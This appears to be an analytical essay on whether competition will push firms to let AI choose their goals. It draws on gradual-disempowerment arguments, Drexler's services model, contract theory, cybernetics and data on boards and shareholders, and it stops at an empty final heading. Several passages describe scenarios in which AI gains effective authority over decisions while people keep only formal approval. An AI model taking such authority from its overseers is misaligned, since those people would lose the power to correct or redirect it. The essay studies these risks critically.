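# Does competition force people to hand AI the choice of goals, or only the work?

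## What does it mean to keep the goals and delegate the work?

To delegate is to hand a task to someone else while keeping some say over the result. Economists call the party who wants the task done the principal and the party who does it the agent. The agent may be an employee, another firm or, increasingly, an AI system. Competition gives firms a reason to delegate more to AI, because a firm that refuses will lose business to any rival that uses AI to plan deliveries or answer customers more cheaply.

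Competition's effect on the choice of goals is less clear. A firm could give AI nearly all of its work and still keep human direction, which means that people set the goals and can change them, whoever does the work. But the pressure that leads firms to give AI the work could also lead them to give it the choice of goals.

Managers already have a way to keep the goals and delegate the work. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes management by delegation, in which a manager sets the goals, constraints and required quality, and the staff choose their methods and tools. Taylorism, by contrast, standardises each procedure and controls it from the centre. The paper recommends delegation as a model for AI, provided that the staff have the skill for the task and the manager gives feedback on the outcome, which requires a manager who can still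 judge it.

Members of the public seem to make the same distinction. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), found that participants judged how much work an AI should do separately from who should keep authority over consequential decisions. These preferences show that the distinction makes sense to people, but not that a firm under competitive pressure can keep to it.

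### Four levels of decision

Most decisions in a real firm fall somewhere between "goals" and "work", so the two categories are too coarse. One example would be a grocery delivery firm that has a fleet of vans and serves six cities.

The firm first automates its delivery routes. This is execution, which means carrying out a given plan. Managers have already decided that orders should arrive within the hour at the lowest cost, and the software works out each van's route. If it does this badly, customers complain the same evening.

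The firm next has software set the fee for each delivery slot. This affects where the vans go, though it looks at first like more execution. The firm has only so many vans, and a higher fee in one district on a Friday evening frees vans for another. Soon the same software is dividing vans, drivers and discounts among districts. This is resource allocation, which means deciding how to split money, staff, machines and computing power among uses.

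The pricing system now holds the best data on which cities lose money, so the managers ask it which cities to serve, and later let it open and close depots by itself. This is strategy, the choice of which course to take towards a goal, including which markets to enter or leave. Strategic mistakes are much harder to spot because the results take years to appear, and nobody sees the profits the firm would have made in a city it left.

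People who delegate the work still set the goals. They decide, and can revise, what the organisation is for and what counts as success. In the grocery firm, they decide whether to put this year's profit or growth first, whether the firm owes a service to housebound customers on routes that lose money, and whether it should give up groceries and sell its routing software. If an AI system settles these questions, no human decision takes precedence over the system's.

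### Being in control

Writing on AI risk often refers to "loss of control", usually without defining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. Under this definition, people don't control an outcome that was certain to happen anyway, such as the sunrise, or one they reached by luck, such as winning the lottery.

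They list four requirements for control. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. The system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs it. The goals of its parts must also be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. Only the first requirement is about choosing goals; the others are about reaching them. On this definition, delegation can increase control. A grocery firm whose software detects every traffic jam and reroutes within seconds meets its goals more reliably than one with a tired dispatcher.

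Chin and colleagues also arrange goals in a hierarchy. Ideals, such as a mission or an end valued for itself, sit at the top, with strategic, tactical and operational goals below. These roughly match the four levels above. Execution is operational, resource allocation is mostly tactical, and goal-setting covers the ideals and the highest strategic goals. Their levels differ partly in how soon anyone can tell that a decision was wrong. Operational choices are often easy to falsify, while strategic ones are very hard to falsify. For that reason, Chin and colleagues would let organisations use AI to set low-level goals, with checks, but would confine it to an "advisory" role on high-level ones, where it would provide analysis without even suggesting candidate goals.

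People can lose control at one level and keep it at another. One example is a delivery company. If one driver loses control of a truck, the company sends a replacement and the parcels still arrive. If an earthquake stops most of the drivers, the company also loses control of timely delivery. On an ordinary day, the company does not control how each driver steers, and does not need to. Keeping control at a higher level can even require giving it up at a lower one, as with skilled staff who find good solutions only when managers leave them alone.

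The reverse case, in which a firm can achieve a goal but can't choose a different one, matters more for human direction. Chin and colleagues define f(g, s) as "yes" if a system s can reliably achieve a goal g, and "no" otherwise. A firm is in control of a particular goal g if f(g, s) is "yes" for some available s. To be in control without qualification, it must also be free to choose g. Suppose the grocery firm's AI meets every target the founders wrote ten years ago. The firm is in control of those goals, but if nobody can now give the AI different ones, its people are no longer in control.

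Whether a decision is strategic or operational also depends on whose point of view you take. Hiring a driver is an operational decision for the company, but taking the job may be a strategic one for the driver. Anyone who claims that "people" kept the goals should therefore say which people.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) shows why these distinctions matter. It argues that humans could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover.

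They argue that economies, states and cultures currently serve human wants fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers cannot neglect them entirely. Workers have received around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and they spend their wages on what they want produced. If AI replaces human labour and thought, both the steering and the dependence weaken. AI systems may also be more effective at pursuing harmful outcomes that the economy already rewards. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, as when firms use their wealth to shape regulation. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, even though each AI system may have followed its local instructions.

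Kulveit and colleagues think competition will force firms to hand AI decisions as well as labour. They expect AI eventually to make "better and faster decisions about investments, supply chain optimization, and resource allocation", so companies that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind, possibly until they could not compete at all. This forecast relies on general books about AI and business, and the passage gives no example of a firm that outcompeted its rivals by handing over such decisions.

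Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, tells an openly speculative story in which a company's AI writes advertisements from detailed instructions for a year. The managers then find it more efficient to simply ask for a new campaign. Such open-ended tasks lead companies to give AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, and AI ends up making strategic decisions "now reserved for CEOs or politicians". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a similar progression, in which AI goes from composing emails to supervising whole departments. Neither account identifies the point at which the choice of goals passes from people to AI.

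Suppose AI takes over only the work. It packs the groceries, drives the vans and answers the complaints, while people decide where the money goes, which cities to serve and what the firm is for. Much of the argument still holds. Workers lose wages and bargaining power, and a state that no longer depends on their taxes has less reason to heed them. But human owners and managers still control the resources, so the danger is that a few people hold too much power over everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this from their main concern, that power passes to AI systems. Concentrated human power can be terrible, but identifiable people with human purposes would still be in charge and could change course.

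In a middle case, AI takes over resource allocation and strategy, but people still set the goals. The sentence about investments and resource allocation supports at most this case, because being better at choosing investments does not by itself let an AI system choose their purpose. A board might let AI allocate all the company's spending and still decide what the spending is for, much as shareholders are supposed to do with the managers of the companies they own. The argument therefore still needs a reason why human goal-setting would also be a competitive disadvantage, or why the goals people set would stop governing what the AI does.

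### Three claims in one

The prediction that "AI will set the goals" can mean that AI will advise people on goals, that AI will in practice choose them, or that people will lose the power to change them. These claims need different evidence.

Advice is the easiest to establish, because it already happens. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Technology Management* (2025) reports observed use of generative AI to draft strategies, goals and objectives from a user's input. The evidence needed is an AI-written proposal about goals, given to people who then decide. In the grocery firm, the managers would read the system's list of cities to abandon and perhaps strike out two. Even heavy reliance on such advice need not be a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), on disempowerment in everyday use of AI, treats deference as harmless in itself and harmful only if it leads people to, for instance,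 a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not authentically theirs.

Managers' formal approval does not rule out that AI in practice chooses the goals. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, while managers keep the formal right to sign. Earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly indicates that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express, even when they retain final approval. People may also approve work without checking it. Chin and colleagues recount that seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process before Starbucks Korea's disastrous "Tank Day" promotion of May 2026, and some signed without opening the attachments. The offending slogan, allegedly produced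 by a generative AI tool, was reportedly added later without any approval. This was a marketing decision, far less consequential than choosing a company's purpose, but it shows that even several signatures can be weak evidence of human control.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI primarily makes, along with the scale of unsupervised AI spending. It is hard to tell when AI "primarily" makes a decision, because a board that accepts nineteen proposals in twenty may have stopped choosing or may simply agree with them. One test would be to have the directors record their own ranking of goals before they see the AI's, then check which ranking the firm follows where the two differ. Another would be to replace the AI model while the directors and the market stay the same. If the firm's goals change with the model, the model was doing much of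 the choosing. If the goals stay the same and the directors regularly reject proposals, the claim that AI chooses the goals looks weak.

Losing the power to change goals goes further than delegation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A failed attempt at change would be strong evidence that people had lost this power. The grocery firm's board might vote to serve housebound customers, yet six months later the vans still go only where margins are highest. Or the board might want to replace the system but find that nobody left in the firm can run a depot without it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this second kind of dependence, as people lose their skills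 and switching AI off becomes harder. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes a political version of the argument, in which each decision that bypasses people weakens their institutions' ability to judge the next, until people hold votes and formal authority without actual power. Both describe a possible future without documenting a case.

People can lose this power even if AI never chooses a goal. As Chin and colleagues note, an organisation that has spent heavily on a system built around one set of goals may be unwilling or unable to replace it when those goals become outdated.

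A successful reversal is evidence that people can still take back control. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants handled two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it cut its headcount. It later admitted that it had gone too far and resumed hiring. But Klarna was taking back work rather than the choice of goals, and there were still people to hire. A firm that took back its investment decisions or its choice of markets from AI, and survived, would be much better evidence. Where no firm has tried, we should measure how hard it would be. If running the grocery firm for a week without its AI becomes harder every year, its people are losing the power to change its goals, whether or not they have yet wanted to change them.

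## Is setting goals cheap enough to keep?

If people can keep choosing a firm's goals with almost no disadvantage to the firm, a rival that leaves the choice to AI gains almost nothing, and other firms have no reason to follow. The disadvantage does look small at first. A grocery firm makes millions of operational decisions a year but only a handful about its purpose. Its directors usually have weeks to think about those few, and the answer often fits on a page.

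### Drexler's argument

Eric Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) while he was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services that perform bounded tasks, rather than as a single agent with its own aims. In one short section, he argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

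Drexler concedes that competition will push people to let AI decide wherever it makes better decisions than they do, counting both speed and quality. His examples are missile defence and high-frequency trading, where anyone who stops to approve each action will lose to someone who doesn't.

Strategy is different because a strategic plan guides action over months or years, which makes the quality of the choice matter more than its speed. The stakes are also higher, and the criteria for a good choice are often ambiguous.

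Slowness alone would not keep people in charge, since AI might choose strategies better as well as faster. Drexler replies that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can benefit from its reasoning and still make the choice. He would have the AI compare options by Pareto criteria, dropping an option only if another is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. People would then choose among the remaining options, such as a cheap plan and a safe one. Developers can have the AI predict what would follow from each option without rewarding it for getting people to choose a particular one.

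People can plan ahead for sudden events that seem to call for faster decisions than they can make. Drexler points to US nuclear strategy, which officials have planned and revised over decades but which provides for an immediate counterstrike. Similarly, a grocery company's board could decide in January how its software should respond if a rival halves its delivery fees. If that happened in June, the software could respond within seconds. Drexler thinks few events would require a large, unplanned change of strategy at superhuman speed. Even then, a leader could choose quickly from a menu of good options.

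The last premise is that as leaders hand AI higher-level decisions, the risks grow and the benefits shrink, unless leaders are highly confident that AI will choose as people would prefer. Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", and calls the arguments for ceding strategic control under competitive pressure "surprisingly weak".

This argument is about strategy, but it should apply even more strongly to goals, which people revise less often. Some of its premises are weaker than others. If AI becomes reliably aligned, the risk that deters leaders from delegating will shrink, and the argument will depend on delegation having only slight benefits. Drexler expects surprises to be rare partly because leaders will have superintelligent advice, but their rivals will have it too and may use it to do things nobody foresaw. The phrase "forcibly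 dislodged" is also broad. Drexler mentions leaders who lose the trust of more powerful people, and investors who think a chief executive is too slow could appoint one who delegates more.

Drexler proposed the same basic design before and after the report. In a 2018 talk with the same title, Drexler chose military planning as a hard case. Commanders would ask a system for plans that struck different balances between the effect on enemy forces, civilian deaths and international opinion. They would not want it to guess what they wanted. In 2023, Drexler described an "open agency model" that keeps strategic decision-making separate from planning, execution and auditing. The model fits best where a project needs many skills coordinated over time, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and less well where decision cycles are fast.

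A more recent essay, Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, compares this arrangement to the way institutions already run large projects. Competing AI systems propose plans and criticise each other's. People choose among the plans with help from AI advisers, and specialised systems carry out bounded tasks within fixed budgets. Each plan includes a way to revise it. The essay also gives rivals a reason to hold back. If AI could multiply the world's resources a thousandfold, getting 90 per cent of them instead of half would matter less than making sure the expansion happened at all.

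But Drexler explicitly presents the essay as an analysis of options, not a prediction. It describes how human choice and very capable AI could coexist, which is a weaker claim than the 2019 forecast that competition would leave the choice with people. Drexler also expects AI to get around bottlenecks, sometimes by "bypassing inflexible organizations entirely". A firm whose directors take months over every choice could be one of them.

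### What the delay costs

Drexler gives no figures, but a simple formula shows what his argument needs:

yearly cost = decisions that need a person × days of delay for each × loss per day of delay

Suppose a firm has ten such decisions a year, each delays work by five days, and each day of delay costs 0.01 per cent of annual profit. The yearly cost is 10 × 5 × 0.01, or 0.5 per cent of profit, a loss few firms would fail over. Having people make these decisions would pay for itself if it prevented one mistake per decade costing 5 per cent of a year's profit.

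Suppose markets speed up and the ten decisions become 500. If nothing else changes, the cost rises to 25 per cent of profit. To justify that, people would have to prevent losses worth two and a half years' profit every decade. A rival without the delay could use its extra profit to cut prices until the slower firm had to change or close.

| Decisions needing a person | Days of delay each | Loss per day, as a share of annual profit | Yearly cost, as a share of annual profit |
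|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.01% | 25% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.27% | 13.5% |

The three quantities in the formula behave differently in practice. The loss per day is roughly capped at an average day's profit, which is about 0.27 per cent of the annual total, so a firm that stopped all work during each of the ten decisions would lose about 13.5 per cent of its annual profit. It could lose more if a rival used the pause to take a market permanently. The delay can shrink, because AI can prepare the options in advance and people can decide within hours. The number of decisions has no obvious limit, so the argument depends mainly on how many decisions need a person.

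Most of Drexler's premises are reasons to think that having people set the goals will cause little delay. A board that approves a strategy with planned responses to later events makes one decision in place of hundreds. Directors can also debate next year's goals while this year's plan is running, since only the days the firm spends waiting for a decision count as delay. Giving them a menu of good options shortens any delay that remains.

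Shorter delays may mean that people give each decision less thought. Five hundred decisions a year is about two per working day, or fifty at each meeting of a board that meets ten times a year. If each decision deserves a day's thought, the firm needs the equivalent of two full-time people, which a large company can easily afford, but a part-time board couldn't do that much work. It would have to pass decisions to human managers or approve them with very little thought. If it approved them that way, the firm would keep its profit but lose most of the benefit of having people choose.

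Faster markets may also affect strategy more than goals. If product lines last weeks instead of years, the grocery firm may have to decide fifty times as often which markets to enter, but it doesn't have to reconsider that often whether it owes a service to housebound customers. Letting people set strategy could therefore become a serious competitive disadvantage while letting them set goals remained a minor one, provided that a goal stated once is enough to settle later cases.

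### Where instructions run out

People probably cannot keep the choice of goals by giving an AI a short instruction. Suppose a retailer's board tells its AI to maximise profit over five years while treating customers fairly. The instruction does not specify whether the firm may charge more in a district with no other shop, or whether it may stop serving a village where twenty elderly customers depend on it. Every short instruction leaves out far more than it covers. Advertisers who give a platform only a goal and a budget leave it a similar range of choices.

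Economists have studied the same problem in contracts. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) distinguishes between specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything it leaves out. Listing every right over an asset for every situation is impractical, so every real contract is incomplete. Grossman and Hart define ownership as holding the residual rights. In their example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a certain number of copies of a book, then learns that another print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention a second run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it.

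An instruction to an AI system is incomplete in the same way, and someone or something has to make the choices it leaves out. A grocery firm that owns its software has the right to make them. But unless the software stops to ask, it will act before anyone at the firm knows there was a choice. The firm keeps formal authority, but real authority over that choice has passed to the AI. A firm that rents its AI is in an even weaker position, because the supplier holds any rights over the system that the contract doesn't give away, possibly including the right to change the model.

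Grossman and Hart's model also offers a possible reason why the gaps may be manageable. Two managers sign a contract and invest in their relationship before they know what conditions they will face. At that stage, they cannot describe every production decision that might come up. Once they know the conditions, only a few decisions turn out to matter, and they can negotiate over those. Similarly, a board would not have to foresee every situation, as long as it could answer questions when they arose.

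The model assumes, however, that this later negotiation costs nothing, which amounts to setting the delay in the formula to zero. It also assumes that both sides have the same information, but a board is unlikely to have as much as a system that processes every order and complaint.

The theory gives one reason why keeping control over AI might involve a smaller loss than keeping control over people. In Grossman and Hart's model, a firm that buys its supplier takes the residual rights away from the supplier's manager, who then expects a smaller share of the gains and puts less into the business. Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* therefore treats residual control rights as a good with an optimal allocation, which sometimes splits them between several owners. An AI system that does not work for a share of the gains has no such reason to make less effort. People could keep all the residual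 rights over such a system without this loss, although a supplier that develops the AI would still care about its own share.

### Does a controller need as many responses as there are disturbances?

A more general version of the objection comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, proved what he called the law of requisite variety. In its simplest form, one side produces disturbances and a regulator responds to each, and the two together determine the outcome. Ashby assumes that no single response leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances. The number of different outcomes then can't be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. If we measure all three in bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice, the law becomes:

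variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

If a board can give eight different instructions (3 bits) and its firm faces 1,024 kinds of event (10 bits), the firm will end up with at least 128 different outcomes (7 bits), however wisely the board chooses. Only a larger set of possible instructions can lower that minimum. Ashby argued that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly described as total, was "just 1 man-power" when measured as regulation. By the same measure, ten directors have the control of ten people, however much their company owns.

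Ashby also explained how control by short instructions is possible, even though the point above seems to rule it out. The person who chooses the target need not be the one who deals with the disturbances. If a controller sets the target and a perfect regulator has the variety needed to handle every disturbance, the controller has complete control over the outcome.

Ashby considered a water bath that someone wants to keep at a fixed temperature. It needs correcting 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year, and each correction is a one-bit choice between heating and cooling. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the thermostat makes 36,500 bits' worth of correct choices in its first year, about 36 times what its designer put in. The extra information comes from the environment, through temperature readings that the designer never has to see. Similarly, twenty people who could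 never adjust the temperature in two thousand rooms by hand may be able to maintain two thousand air conditioners.

The method works because the disturbances repeat. Ashby imagined a bath that faces only draughts, sunshine and cold objects. Over 400 disturbances, these can occur in 3^400 different orders, but a machine with three correct responses can handle all of them. This suggests it is better to count the distinct questions that need a person's answer than the individual decisions. A board can settle a thousand price changes with one answer if they all raise the same question about fairness, but it needs a new answer when a new kind of conflict arises between things that people value. If AI makes markets faster but the same questions keep coming up, setting goals will still take little effort. The effort will grow if AI keeps opening up products and methods that raise new questions,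 even if no market moves any faster.

A thermostat needs only one number, but a board may care about profit, safety, staff, customers and the firm's reputation, and want to balance them differently in different circumstances. A one-line instruction can't convey all of this. For the outcomes to reflect it, the AI has to get the rest from the directors or from what it has already learned about them.

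Chin and colleagues apply Ashby's law to human control and add that timing is part of variety. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will not keep a room comfortable, however powerful the heater is. Likewise, a board that meets every quarter could leave a misreading of its goals uncorrected for three months. They also describe a trade-off between variety and alignment. A delivery company that limits its drivers' discretion keeps them closer to its goals but gives up some of their ability to deal with surprises. Rules for AI involve a similar trade-off, which the delay formula leaves out. A board that forbids a profitable tactic loses that profit even if nobody waits for a decision.

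### Which choices need a person?

AI could fill most of the gaps itself by predicting what people would say. Drexler expects AI systems to model people's approval and disapproval well enough to reject plans that people would obviously hate. But people are the authority on what they want. An AI may know far more than the directors about delivery costs and still be wrong about how much profit they would give up to keep serving a village. If the directors disagree with its prediction of their wishes, the AI should correct the prediction.

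Drexler treats human oversight of design as a source of value, because the work is meant to give people what they want and someone has to find out what that is. This is convincing for customers, since a firm that asks them what they want will probably sell more than one that guesses. It is less convincing for directors and owners. Learning that the grocery firm's board cares about housebound customers is valuable to the board, but it gives the firm no advantage in the market, so a rival that never asks its own board loses no sales.

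Asking people to choose goals can take little of their time if the AI asks only about the choices that matter. Ashby gives the example of finding one particular atom among the roughly 10^73 he estimates are in the visible universe. Checking a million atoms a second would take far too long to be practical. But someone who could ask which half of the universe contained the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, would need only about 243 questions, or just over four minutes at one question per second. A board that answers a few hundred well-chosen questions a year could in principle pick out one policy from an enormous number.

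The example depends on being able to divide the possibilities. Ashby notes that this kind of fast selection works when a system consists of parts that can be set separately. Directors can settle the delivery area first and the returns policy second if the right answer to one doesn't depend on the other. If every answer depends on all the others, they can't settle any question until they know the rest. They may also have no settled preference until they see the consequences.

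The AI also has to recognise which choices matter, which is a harder problem. If it mistakes a moral question for a routine one, the directors never hear about it, and the count of decisions needing a person comes out too low. Firms could check for this afterwards without slowing the work. Suppose the AI settles 10,000 choices without asking, and the directors review a random 100. If they would have reversed two, they can estimate that about 200 of the 10,000 went against their wishes. A few of those may be serious, so the directors should also separately review the choices with the largest effects. A low reversal rate would support Drexler's view much better than the board's continued approval of the annual plan.

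### Delay that machines cannot remove

Some of the delay would remain even if no person made the final decision. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reviews how AI might change conflict between hackers and defenders, an area where speed might be expected to push people out first. Many individual actions already happen at network speed, but operations and strategy move much more slowly because people and bureaucracies have to work through complicated concerns. Lohn argues that even full delegation to superhuman machines might not remove these delays, because the people with a stake in a decision have different preferences, often unstated, and someone has to find out what they are.

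The formula for competitive cost should therefore count only the extra delay from having people decide. If a decision takes five days, and four of them go on consulting staff, customers and regulators, a rival that let AI decide would spend those four days too. Only the remaining day counts, so the cost of 500 decisions falls from 25 per cent of profit to 5 per cent.

A firm can also move faster than its rivals by not asking its staff or neighbours what they want, whether a person or an AI is in charge. Lohn writes that the pace of strategic decisions depends more on "brazenness and willingness to delegate" than on technology. A firm that skips this consultation may later face strikes, lawsuits or lost customers. If it doesn't, competition favours ignoring people's wishes, and keeping a human chief executive doesn't prevent that.

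Lohn suggests that defenders could delegate authority in advance for quick tactical choices, such as whether to wipe a compromised computer. They could also write purchasing rules that automatically approve new versions of a product they have already accepted. In both cases, one human decision covers many later ones, as Drexler proposes. But Lohn warns that cutting out approvals brings technical, social and legal risks that organisations may not accept.

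Lohn also identifies a pressure to delegate that the arithmetic leaves out. An organisation may hand over strategic decisions because it fears that an adversary will gain an advantage by doing so first. Lohn thinks this fear may speed up delegation more than real improvements in AI do. He calls his assessments preliminary, and this one rests on reasoning rather than an observed case. Still, it exposes a gap in Drexler's argument. The argument shows at most that leaders have little to gain from giving up strategic control, but leaders act on what they believe they have to gain. A board that loses 0.5 per cent by keeping control may believe it loses 25 per cent, and it usually can't check, because rivals don't reveal how they make decisions. It might then let an automated chief executive run the firm and gradually stop checking in, even though it would have lost very little by waiting for its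 own directors to decide.

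## Do shareholders and boards steer the firms they own?

The hope that people can keep choosing the goals while AI does the work rests largely on the precedent of company owners. For about a century, the owners of most large American companies have let hired managers run them, and they still collect the profits. If owners with little time and little knowledge of the business can direct managers who know far more, perhaps people can direct AI in the same way. The precedent supports this hope only to the extent that owners actually direct their managers.

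### Owners without control

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that owners direct very little. In the largest American companies, they wrote, "control is maintained in large measure apart from ownership".

Means (1931) had published the underlying figures a year earlier in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*. He defined control as the actual power to choose all or most of a company's directors, then tried to establish who held that power in the 200 largest railroads, utilities and industrial firms. Managers held it in 44 per cent of the companies, which had 58 per cent of the combined wealth of all 200. One person or a small group owned half or more of the shares in only 11 per cent of the companies.

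Managers could hold this power without owning much stock because nobody else owned much either. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad had 0.34 per cent of the stock, and the top twenty together had 2.7 per cent. A small shareholder could ignore the annual election or sign a proxy, a form that handed the vote to a committee. The managers appointed the committee, so in effect they chose the directors who were supposed to supervise them, with shareholders acting as what Means called a "rubber stamp".

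A large shareholder could still force out a chairman. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 per cent of Standard Oil of Indiana, asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign over certain transactions. Stewart refused, and the whole board backed him. Rockefeller had to campaign for other shareholders' support, and in 1929 he won 65 per cent of the votes cast and removed Stewart. Means wondered whether anyone with less money and prestige could have done it.

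The evidence for a general shift was thinner than the 1932 book suggested. Cheffins, in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, points out that Berle and Means had direct evidence for only 21 of the 88 companies they classed as management-controlled. A 1940 government inquiry with legal powers to collect the data found that only 61 of the top 200 companies had no controlling owner. Ownership did become more dispersed after the Second World War. Institutions such as pension funds have since bought most of the shares, and they could combine against managers. Cheffins argues that they usually stay passive, especially funds that track a stock-market index and compete by keeping costs low.

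### Why the arrangement survives competition

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, explain how firms whose managers have so much freedom survive competition from firms run by their owners. They divide each decision into four steps: proposing a course of action (initiation), approving it (ratification), carrying it out (implementation), and measuring the results and setting the rewards (monitoring). They call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". In a grocery firm, a regional manager might propose and build a new depot, while the board approves the plan and later compares the depot's profits with the forecast.

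Risk is part of the explanation. A large firm needs a lot of money and may lose it. Thousands of investors can each put in a little and spread their savings over many firms, which reduces the risk each one bears. If only managers could own shares, the firm would have to choose managers partly for their wealth, and they would avoid risky investments that might cut its costs.

Knowledge also matters. Staff at every level know details that are hard to pass on, so it is efficient to let them make the proposals. But they are then spending other people's money, so firms limit the damage by not letting anyone both manage and control the same decision. Fama and Jensen argue that in large organisations the benefits of this system generally exceed its costs, so the firm can sell at a low price and survive. In a small firm where one or two people know everything important, it is cheaper for them to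 own the business and make all the decisions.

An AI manager fits this scheme easily. It would propose and carry out plans that people approve and check. Like a hired manager, it would not bear the losses from its own bad decisions, so the firm would still need separate control. But the argument does not require the controllers to be human. If a second AI system could approve plans and measure results better and more cheaply than a board, the same reasoning implies that competition would favour it.

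AI might also gather into one system the knowledge that staff now hold separately. Fama and Jensen consider a similar case, the small nonprofit, where a few people know everything but have no claim to the proceeds. Letting those people decide everything would be more efficient if they had no conflicting interests. Since they may have such interests, Fama and Jensen still expect these organisations to separate control from management. By the same logic, the case for a board over a very well-informed AI depends on distrust of the AI, so like Drexler's argument it weakens as AI becomes more reliably aligned.

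### How often boards refuse

Approval is a real check only if the board would sometimes refuse. Boards meet in private, so researchers usually have to guess what happens there. For *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) obtained complete minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held at least about half the shares. The minutes covered one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. They included 155 board meetings and, at nine of the companies, 247 committee meetings. Schwartz-Ziv coded all 2,459 items by subject, whether the board made a decision, and whether it followed the chief executive.

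Boards wholly or partly refused the chief executive's proposal in 2.5 per cent of decisions, and in only 1 per cent of those on business issues. More than half the items boards discussed were updates that needed no decision, and about 1 per cent concerned strategy. When one firm had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive clearly had real authority over the decision, negotiating with the candidates, choosing one and then telling the board. The board never voted on the choice, but approved the legal papers two meetings later.

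These findings make Drexler's proposal that people choose from a menu of good options look harder to carry out. Management offered these boards more than one option in about 1 per cent of decisions. Directors who asked for alternatives usually wanted management to say which it preferred. One board faced a choice between two sets of accounting assumptions that would greatly change the firm's reported results. It refused to choose, told the people who disagreed to settle on one set, and made the decision only after months of dispute.

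However, in 63 per cent of meetings, the directors asked for more information, took some initiative or departed from the chief executive's wishes at least once.

These firms may be unusual because ministers appointed their directors, but more recent figures from South Korea are even more one-sided. The Asia Business Daily's *Survey of Board Agendas at 100 Listed Affiliates of Top Conglomerates*, published in June 2026, covered 2,929 agenda items. Boards rejected or deferred eight because of dissent, and amended nine others at the suggestion of outside directors. In most of the eight cases, company insiders or the controlling shareholder also objected. Many of these firms have a controlling family, so a board's approval may mean only that the main owner had already decided, in which case the owner is steering the firm, but not through the board.

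A refusal rate close to zero may mean that directors approve whatever they receive, or that managers propose only what they expect directors to approve. An outside director at a Korean conglomerate told the newspaper that companies often avoid submitting items that are likely to fail. If so, boards have some influence that the votes don't show.

In the Israeli minutes, two boards each thought their chief executive's proposed budget needed large cuts. One made the chief executive write a new budget. The other gave in when its chief executive said that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence. The second case was recorded as agreement, so voting records can hide a board's defeat as well as its influence.

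### What shareholders change by voting

Shareholders elect a firm's directors, but *Total Governance* (Gramitto Ricci and Greenwood, 2025) explains that American company law does not let shareholders run the firm. Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote and vote on executives' pay, but most of these votes are advisory.

Shareholders seldom vote against management. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Review*, examined votes in the first half of 2026 at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US firms. Shareholder proposals won a majority in 30 of 398 votes. Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, also counted 30 successes that season and found that boards had not opposed eight of them. Shareholders rejected executives' pay in 19 of 2,179 votes. Directors received about 95 per cent support on average, and only 50 got less than half. Directors who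 lose do not always leave, and Westcott reports that proposals to make them go within nine months won 14.8 per cent support.

Of the 30 shareholder proposals that passed, 27 were about governance, such as having every director stand for election each year. Shareholders came closest to voting on what a company is for when they considered 147 proposals on social, environmental and workforce matters, none of which passed. Managers aren't solely responsible for this, since most of the votes cast were against the proposals. Many shareholders may be content with profit as the goal. But investment funds vote on behalf of savers who, as Gramitto Ricci and Greenwood note, often don't know which companies they own, so the result is weak evidence of what those savers want.

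Even with management's support, a majority of shareholders cannot always change a firm's rules. *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, covers 47 cases in which management asked shareholders to abolish supermajority rules, which require more than a simple majority for certain changes. Only 57 per cent of these proposals passed, although all but one had the support of more than half of all outstanding shares. The rest failed largely because of rules that earlier shareholders or managers had left behind.

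### What dismissals and activists change

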